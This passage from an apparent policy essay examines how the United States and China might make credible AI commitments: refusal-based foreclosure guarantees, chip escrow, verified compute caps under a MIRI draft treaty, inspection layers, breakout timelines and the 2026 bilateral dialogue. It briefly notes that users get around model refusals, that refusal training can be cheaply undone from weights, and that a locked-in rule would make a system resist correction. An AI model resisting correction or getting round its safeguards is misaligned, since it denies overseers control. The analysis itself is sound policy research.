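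Whether American voters would punish a broken promise is also uncertain. Two survey experiments found that people disapproved of leaders who broke promises to stay out of a conflict or keep the peace, but Takei and a colleague could not reproduce one of the results. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the country.

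### Removing the option altogether

If no penalty is large enough, the United States could try to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems might have these abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, even on the government's orders. A rival that was confident in such a guarantee would not need to trust American leaders.

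But these abilities may come with general intelligence, in which case developers would have to find and remove them. Making a system refuse reliably is no easier, since users still get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent.

Checking the guarantee would be harder still. A rival would have to know that every AI system it could see obeyed the rule and that the United States had no secret system that didn't. Inspecting a model once would not be enough, because anyone who holds its parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The United States would also want to hide technical details that might help its rivals build better AI.

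The guarantee would also have to cover what AI invents. A system that refused to design weapons might still discover a material or manufacturing method that engineers could use to build them. If it refused all research with a possible military use, it would be much less valuable for science and medicine.

AI already helps to develop new AI, so a system with the guarantee would also have to refuse to work on any successor without it. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

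A guarantee that survived would create other dangers. Developers may need to change a system's goals if they discover a mistake, but this mechanism would by design make the system resist some changes. Someone could also use the same method to lock in a malicious rule.

### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several weaker measures that the United States could combine without waiting for such guarantees, starting with diplomacy. Officials can easily lie in private talks, but a consistent pattern over years gives a rival some evidence that they are sincere. Regular contact also lets the rival notice if American intentions change. American diplomats might learn, before the rival decides to attack, that it doesn't believe their promises. They could also show how other countries would benefit from American AI, for example through new treatments for disease.

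Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing research on AI safety could also signal good intentions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing AI safety research would be useful for safety, but it is weak evidence of restraint because even an aggressive state might do it to help its rivals keep control of their AI.

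The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Officials could remove the rule from a model, so Patell and Guest would require audits, a public process for changes, and strict limits on who could use a model without it. They also consider hardware that blocks certain capabilities, though it may take years to develop.

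Rivals may worry most about secret weapons. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through special access programmes, some of which it can disclose to only a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exemption for weapons that result from advanced AI. The Pentagon could also promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. Appointing senior officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty would make these promises more believable.

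Congress could also make it harder for a president to attack on his own authority. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress authorizes further action. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. An attack with AI-enabled weapons might be over before either deadline.

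New laws would need careful wording to cover a first strike by autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Such a strike might meet neither condition.

Covert operations leave another gap. A president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before one begins. But in extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell nobody beforehand and report later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that these exceptions could keep most or all of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggested setting a fixed deadline and notifying more committees.

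These rules would not stop a president determined to ignore them, and the penalties are small by the model's standard. But the rules would require more people to know about an attack in advance, making it harder to prepare in secret. For a rival close to the threshold in the earlier example, that could be enough to change its decision.

The measures could have the opposite effect, since special rules for AI superweapons might convince a rival that the United States was about to build some. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a new rule is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near.

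### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures, though they think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. One is a version of the deposit, known as escrow. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

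Chips suit this purpose better than money because the United States could use them while they were on deposit. If it got money back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Even so, a temporary deposit might give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

The deposit would have to be worth more than dominance when the United States was tempted to break its promise. AI might make chips so plentiful that a huge deposit of them today would be worth little by then. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips go out of date quickly, so it would have to keep replacing them anyway. If it stopped replacing them, its rivals might take that as a warning.

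An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force. The host could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so American forces would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Finding a host that both Washington and Beijing trusted would be hard. The arrangement would also leave some of America's computing power exposed, whereas the RAND strategies are meant to protect it.

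In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described another idea, "active shields", which are weapons that their owner can use only for defence. A modern version might fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy attack. Simpler restrictions could depend on location. For instance, a missile might disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace.

Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal, and if the rival could check that nobody had removed the restrictions or built other weapons without them. The sensors would also have to be hard to fool. The United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have reason to argue for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A restriction on location would be more robust because the weapon would only have to detect its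 location.

Even a weapon that could never fire first might help an aggressor. A missile shield could protect the United States from retaliation after it had attacked with other weapons, and that concern was much of the reason for the ABM Treaty. This objection would be weaker if nearly all American weapons were purely defensive, but no major power has an arsenal like that.

Patell and Guest's last mechanism, automatic degradation, would punish a first strike by disabling something valuable, such as the power supply to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

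An automatic penalty could do serious harm if a false alarm triggered it. A rival might fake an American attack to shut the data centres down, then launch its own attack while they were offline. If people could override the penalty, a government that had just broken its promise might do so. The United States could also build new AI systems outside the scheme, though this would take time and money and others might notice.

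### Restraint as a grand strategy

A country's general behaviour may affect its rivals' fears more than any mechanism designed for AI. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint as a grand strategy, meaning a state's overall theory of how to make itself secure. They use "restraint" to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more reliance on diplomacy and trade.

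Lonergan and Jensen think the United States is already very secure because of its position and its nuclear weapons. They think an AI gap with China would matter only if it were large enough to endanger the American homeland, and they do not consider China's pursuit of AI an existential threat. They expect AI to have its greatest effect on economic power, so they recommend that Washington invest in data, computing, energy and supply chains at home and make it easier for technology companies to grow.

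They also prefer cooperation to economic coercion, partly because the United States cannot make everything it needs. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have skills that the United States could not easily replace. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths. During a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of critical minerals before backing down. American restrictions on China can therefore provoke costly retaliation.

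Some of this matches the Trump administration's policies, especially its looser regulation and support for data centres. But Lonergan and Jensen criticise the administration's military raids, threats to take land, and restrictions on trade and immigration.

Their strategy could make an American promise more believable, because a country with fewer foreign wars and a smaller military presence abroad can point to a better record of restraint. Yet they still want the United States to try to lead the world in AI, and faster growth at home could make a decisive lead more likely. In the earlier example, suppose their strategy lowered the chance of abuse from 0.4 to 0.3 but raised the chance that the United States got there first from 0.6 to 0.8. The rival's expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120, the same as at the start, and the rival would attack.

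Their confidence about China also depends on nuclear deterrence remaining effective despite advanced AI. If leaders come to doubt this, they will find it hard to maintain a strategy that treats a rival's AI programme as mainly an economic matter.

### Could a rival trust the promise?

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use a superintelligence against them. They say Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. This is one reason they prefer a threat to sabotage dangerous projects.

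The objection is very strong if the rival is sure that the United States wants to trample its interests and will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest accept that their mechanisms would probably not fully reassure such a rival. But Hendrycks and Khoja treat trust as something a state either has or lacks. A rival that is unsure about American intentions could believe a promise only slightly and still decide that war was the greater risk.

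Deterrence also needs some trust. RUSI, a British defence think tank, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the assurance "And if you stop, I won't". A state that gave up its most dangerous AI project under threat of sabotage would need to believe that the other side would not attack it anyway or secretly finish a project of its own. If states cannot believe such promises, MAIM may not work either.

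American leaders are not currently making a promise of restraint easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". The phrase may mean commercial success, but a nervous government in Beijing could reasonably take it more literally.

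## Verified limits on AI development

The United States and China could also agree on limits that keep either of them from gaining a decisive advantage. These limits would apply while the two were still close enough in capability for each to answer cheating by restarting its own programme, whereas a promise not to abuse a decisive advantage would have to hold after one country had become too strong to punish. But each would need some way to tell whether the other was complying.

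*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a treaty setting such limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition that halted development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

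Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign this agreement. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with shared information about chips and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### Capping training runs

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
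|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Many of those are open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so the draft limits how much more anyone may train them.

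Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training, and after training a dangerous model would already exist. They set the compute cap low because they don't know how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory train larger models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two of these, which cap everyone else's training runs at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP respectively.

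Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inventory would not show the difference. By their own account, Claude largely wrote this part of the essay, based on a conversation with one of them. The objection is strong against rules on how people use AI. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which mostly leaves use alone and limits the training of large models, because such training takes thousands of specialised chips.

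### Counting the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would hand over a register of these clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

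Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them over the internet. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own timetable. Governments would find every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and every cluster of more than 100 by day 100, but would have two years to find the smallest.

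New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory they need. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre, although China's chip industry is growing.

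Old chips are the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Dodge and Hochberg also stress that current export controls leak badly. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should give up on arms control and deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, and remote access to them. But this policy, like arms control, depends on governments knowing where chips go. If they can track chips well enough to enforce a strict embargo, they can count at least some of them for a treaty. A treaty would also require inspectors to know what was happening inside China, whereas an embargo can be enforced largely through sellers outside it.

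### Inspections and the response to violations

If one country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, and inspectors could visit each country up to 20 times a year. But an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would leave the accuser without proof.

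The draft's responses to a proven violation range from extra monitoring and sanctions to the surrender of chips. As a last resort, a country could take "Protective Actions" such as sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips or bombing the data centre. The country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation.

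This is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Abecassis has criticised. The main improvement is that both countries would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, and the accused would have had a chance to explain itself. A country that complied would also know that its rival faced the same limit, so it would lose less by stopping.

Even so, a nuclear power that denied cheating would hardly accept the bombing of its data centres because of a clause it had signed years earlier. Between the United States and China, the more believable penalty for cheating is that the other country would resume its own AI development, though that might come too late if the cheat already had a large lead.

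A country that leaves the agreement is supposed to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender its large AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be much harder to stop. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

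### Checking compliance layer by layer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists four things inspectors would have to establish: that developers have described their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that declared data centres are doing no other work, and that no large data centre is missing from the register. A cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to evade. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 30%.

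Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start at once, but results uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation, but people may lie well |
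| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use, but hard for a third party to confirm |
| Sensors near the chips | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips are doing | Needs research and new equipment, but could be added to existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
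| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |

Satellite images would supplement these layers. They can show a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are computing.

Suppose power meters show that a data centre ran at full capacity for 30 days, and the developer declares one training run. Inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run on a small group of computers that both countries trust, and the results match. They then calculate that the whole run should have taken 20 days, so the developer has to explain what the chips did for the other 10 days.

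Imperfect verification methods can be more useful in combination. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation would together have an 87.5% chance. But the methods may not be independent. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

This gives more weight to Dodge and Hochberg's warning that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it. The draft promises whistleblowers and their families asylum, but an engineer in Beijing would still take a much greater risk than one in San Francisco. The methods that are ready now would also work least evenly in the two countries. Sensors and secure chips would reduce that imbalance, but they need more development.

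Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop. They knew of little progress since then, so they counted the two to five years from late 2025. Companies would then need more time to replace or adapt their chips, perhaps one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

Cruder methods could fill part of the gap. With 2025 training methods, chips linked by slow cables can run a finished model but can't easily train a large one, so inspectors could limit the connections. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch off the chips.

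This approach assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models then available could not do much to advance superintelligence. If newer models can do much of the research, inspectors would have to examine what people ask them to do, which is harder and more intrusive. The longer governments wait to agree on limits, the more ordinary use they would have to monitor.

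### Protecting secrets during inspections

AI companies and governments would reasonably worry about what inspectors learned, because the trade-off between transparency and security has blocked many earlier agreements. The MIRI draft would let inspectors see all the training code and data for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data off the site, but they could remember a useful technique.

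The method Baker and colleagues describe would reveal less to the inspectors. Both countries would examine a secure computer before the developer loaded its model and records into it. The computer would then run the agreed tests and might report only a pass or a fail. It would play the same role as the missile sensor at Votkinsk.

Some of the technology exists. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some newer chips, lets two parties combine secret information for one agreed purpose without showing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the technology can work between willing partners, but not that it would withstand a government trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

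*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a monitoring system and for tamper-proof devices that protect privacy. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed both as unfinished work.

Inspectors might never need to see proprietary models, so Dodge and Hochberg go too far in saying that such models make effective verification impossible. Verification is still a serious problem at military sites, however. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive facilities, including less physical access for foreigners. Armed forces might refuse to take part without this exception, but it would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

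### How quickly could hidden chips break the limit?

Breakout means leaving or cheating on a limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, and in training it might do useful work at about 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A secret site with 1,000 of them would reach the cap in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

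or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 3 days. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 11.7 and 1.2 days, because they assume that developers use a less precise number format that lets the chips work faster, and keep them busy 50% of the time.

Developers had already made dozens of models large enough to cross the cap, so crossing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence. The table therefore also shows the time for a run 100 times larger, an arbitrary example of what a dangerous system might need.

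| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Probably low |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Very good |

The draft's procedures might be too slow to stop a run that has already begun. If a suspicious country first asked for an explanation, the accused country would have five days to give one. The Council would then have to agree on an inspection, and inspectors might wait another day to get in. A site with 10,000 chips could pass the cap before they arrived, while a site with 1,000 chips would still be about three weeks away from it if someone had noticed the run on its first day.

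But building a data centre takes far longer than either run, which gives spies more time to look for missing chips, new power lines or engineers who have changed jobs. Because the cap is low, a site small enough to stay hidden would need years to complete the larger run, and one that could finish within a year would probably be large enough to find.

A cheat could try to split a training run across many small sites. Ten hidden clusters of 1,000 chips would be as fast as one cluster of 10,000 if they could share the work efficiently. The draft therefore also bans research into methods of training across scattered, unmonitored sites.

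Monitoring offers much less protection against a country that openly breaks the limits. Its declared data centres would hold many more chips than it could hide, and its soldiers could expel the inspectors. With 1 million chips, it could complete the run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Other countries would know at once but could do little in that time. Destroying the chips in advance would give more warning, perhaps a decade or more if the country also had to rebuild its chip factories, but people would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to avoid that loss.

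### Better algorithms and restrictions on research

Even if nobody cheated, a fixed cap would become weaker because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

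The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

The estimate is uncertain, and small differences matter a great deal.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what takes 10²⁶ today | Equivalent of the 16-chip limit after three years |
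|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 | 7 chips |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 2 chips |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 0.6 of a chip |
| 5 times | 2.9 | 0.1 of a chip |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could suddenly make the threshold inspectors use too high.

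The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

Each government would keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and penalise those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments set up a centre to keep its weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues think similar incentives could help AI researchers who lost their jobs.

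They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Monitoring that many people is feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice. Vaynman and Volpe's concern about technologies whose many uses are hard to tell apart is most serious here, because it can be impossible to distinguish forbidden research from permitted research without reading it.

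An imperfect research ban could still be useful. If it cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 1.3 times, a compute cap would take about four times as long to become a hundred times less effective. The cap might also slow research directly if finding better algorithms requires large experiments, but this effect would be weak if most good ideas need only small ones.

Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent a particular AI capability forever, since chips and algorithms will both keep improving. They would use verification to gain time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues are less confident in defences, because some attacks, for example with biological weapons, may always be much cheaper than protection against them. If they are right, a temporary limit would only postpone the danger, unless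 researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

### Hardware guarantees without a halt

Limits on AI could also allow both countries to continue developing it at a controlled pace. Hardware might make this easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that each powerful chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, keep the chip within an agreed limit, and prove compliance without revealing the chip's work.

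*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the system into new chips or adding it to old ones. As of June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called the devices conceptual and recommended working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as licences that a chip needs to keep running.

Governments could program such chips with a ceiling that rose each year. Or they could bar each country from starting a training run more than twice as large as the other's largest completed one. This second rule would restrain the leader most, and its limit would rise as the follower caught up. A limit on AI could ease the commitment problem without keeping the two states exactly equal. In the earlier numerical example, state A attacked only if its later chance of winning a war would fall from 0.5 to below 0.43, so the limit would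 only have to keep that chance at 0.43 or higher.

Equal training runs would not guarantee equal power, however. A country with better algorithms would get a better model from the same amount of computing, and a country with four times as many chips could run four times as many copies of it. Preserving the balance might therefore also require limits on how much computing each country used to run its best models. Those limits would be more intrusive than limits on training and would affect ordinary customers.

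Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a slowdown would favour China deserves the most weight. China is behind in both leading models and the chips to run them, so an equal ceiling would reduce the American lead. Scher and colleagues concede this about their own draft. A higher ceiling for the United States could preserve some of the lead, but it would give China less reason to sign.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible to stay ahead militarily and to deter China from escalating a conflict. A small lead might do that fairly safely, but one that seemed about to become decisive would give China the strongest reason to attack, and racing as fast as possible offers no obvious way to stop before that point. Their objection to limits is much stronger if China can cheat undetected, because then only the United States would slow down.

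Whoever controlled the hardware's rules might be able to switch off a rival's AI industry, and so might a hacker. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. This would protect each country from the other, but it would also let a country that cheated block enforcement against itself. Chinese officials would also suspect hidden back doors, because most AI chips are American designs. To rule these out, engineers would need to scan finished chips and compare them with the published design, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem.

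### Hiding data centres or inspecting them

Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry. The MIRI draft would do nearly the opposite, forbidding members from deliberately hiding from each other's satellites and other intelligence, and requiring countries to gather their chips at a manageable number of declared sites. Each site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. A full register of these sites would help inspectors, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets.

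Baker and colleagues acknowledge that risk. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical protection could keep declared data centres safe.

Much of the conflict disappears for the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites, so declaring it gives a rival little new information. Its owner can still harden it against attack, as with Cold War missile silos, which were easy to count but hard to destroy.

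Splitting 100,000 chips among 100 sites might protect them from a single attack, but it would make verification harder. Inspectors would have 100 places to visit, and a cheat could more easily pass off an undeclared site as something else. Reliable monitoring devices would help by reducing how often inspectors had to visit each site.

Baker and colleagues also think that technology for protecting secrets could keep the register itself confidential. For example, a country could seal the details of its 100 sites and open 20 of them at random for inspection. If five sites were breaking the rules, inspectors would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one. The other 80 locations would stay secret at first, but data centres, unlike mobile missiles, can't move after an inspection, so repeated inspections would gradually reveal more locations. Random visits also wouldn't reveal a site that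 was missing from the register. To identify one, intelligence agencies would have to know which of the sites they discovered were declared.

The two plans also differ on whether data centres should be easy to destroy. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips where other members could quickly disable them if a country broke the agreement. Mazarr wants to make an attack pointless. Protecting a site against terrorists and small strikes might satisfy both, but protecting it against a superpower would weaken the last resort that the draft agreement relies on. Hardware locks could replace bombing as a way to stop a country from cheating, but only if both countries trusted the locks more than they feared them.

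A country with a secure second strike can stay safe from conquest without secret data centres. It could open its data centres to inspection and keep its missile submarines hidden, as it does now.

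## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They are still far from agreeing to limits like those in the MIRI draft.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. SecurityWeek traced the talks to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November. The two governments seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department and concentrated on safety and critical technologies. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change. The Chinese government also argued in its account of the meeting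 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Books Review's *Before parity* calls this perhaps the most important commitment on AI that the Biden administration secured. It was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to automate that decision. It doesn't cover conventional weapons or software that advises the people who decide, and neither country offered the other a way to verify compliance.

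### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive the dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other nonstate actors. On 20 September he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

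Both governments announced the result after Xi's state visit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. Both announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, which the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while Beijing promised it "in" November. Both also announced a communication channel for incidents, but neither defined an incident.

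They disagreed much more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at its centre (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

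Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and that they held a first session in September. Including the dialogue in trade consultations might protect it from disputes between the two militaries, but exposes it to disputes about trade.

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal noted in *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* that he made no commitment to limit AI development.

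Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent's own department had helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China objected, but the leaders still discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Trump proposed more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

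A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. This was the most specific promise on AI, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account does not mention military AI. Trump did speak of "joint guardrails" at a press conference (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

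Bessent's two sentences also set different standards. Taken literally, the first would rule out ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The second allows small autonomous actions but does not define a major one. A commander who approved a computer's list of targets in a few seconds would also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The 2024 nuclear statement covered much less, but both governments had put it in writing.

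By early December, the understanding still rested only on Bessent's word. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing contacts between the two militaries and slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. American officials were divided over the memorandum. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding on military AI in writing.

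### What the agreements do not restrict

The dialogue and incident channel do not limit how large or capable a model either country may train, how many chips it may run on or whom a company may sell it to. Neither government has promised not to hack or bomb the other's AI projects, which is the first element of Mazarr's strategy. There are no inspections, and the United States can keep restricting chip exports while China keeps building its own chips. As far as either government has said, the warnings are voluntary too.

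Neither government has agreed to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and Frudd notes that the Pentagon announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

An incident channel can prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding, but it can do very little about the commitment problem. In the earlier numerical example, state A attacked because it correctly expected B to become stronger, and a call from B would not have changed that expectation.

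### What a working channel needs

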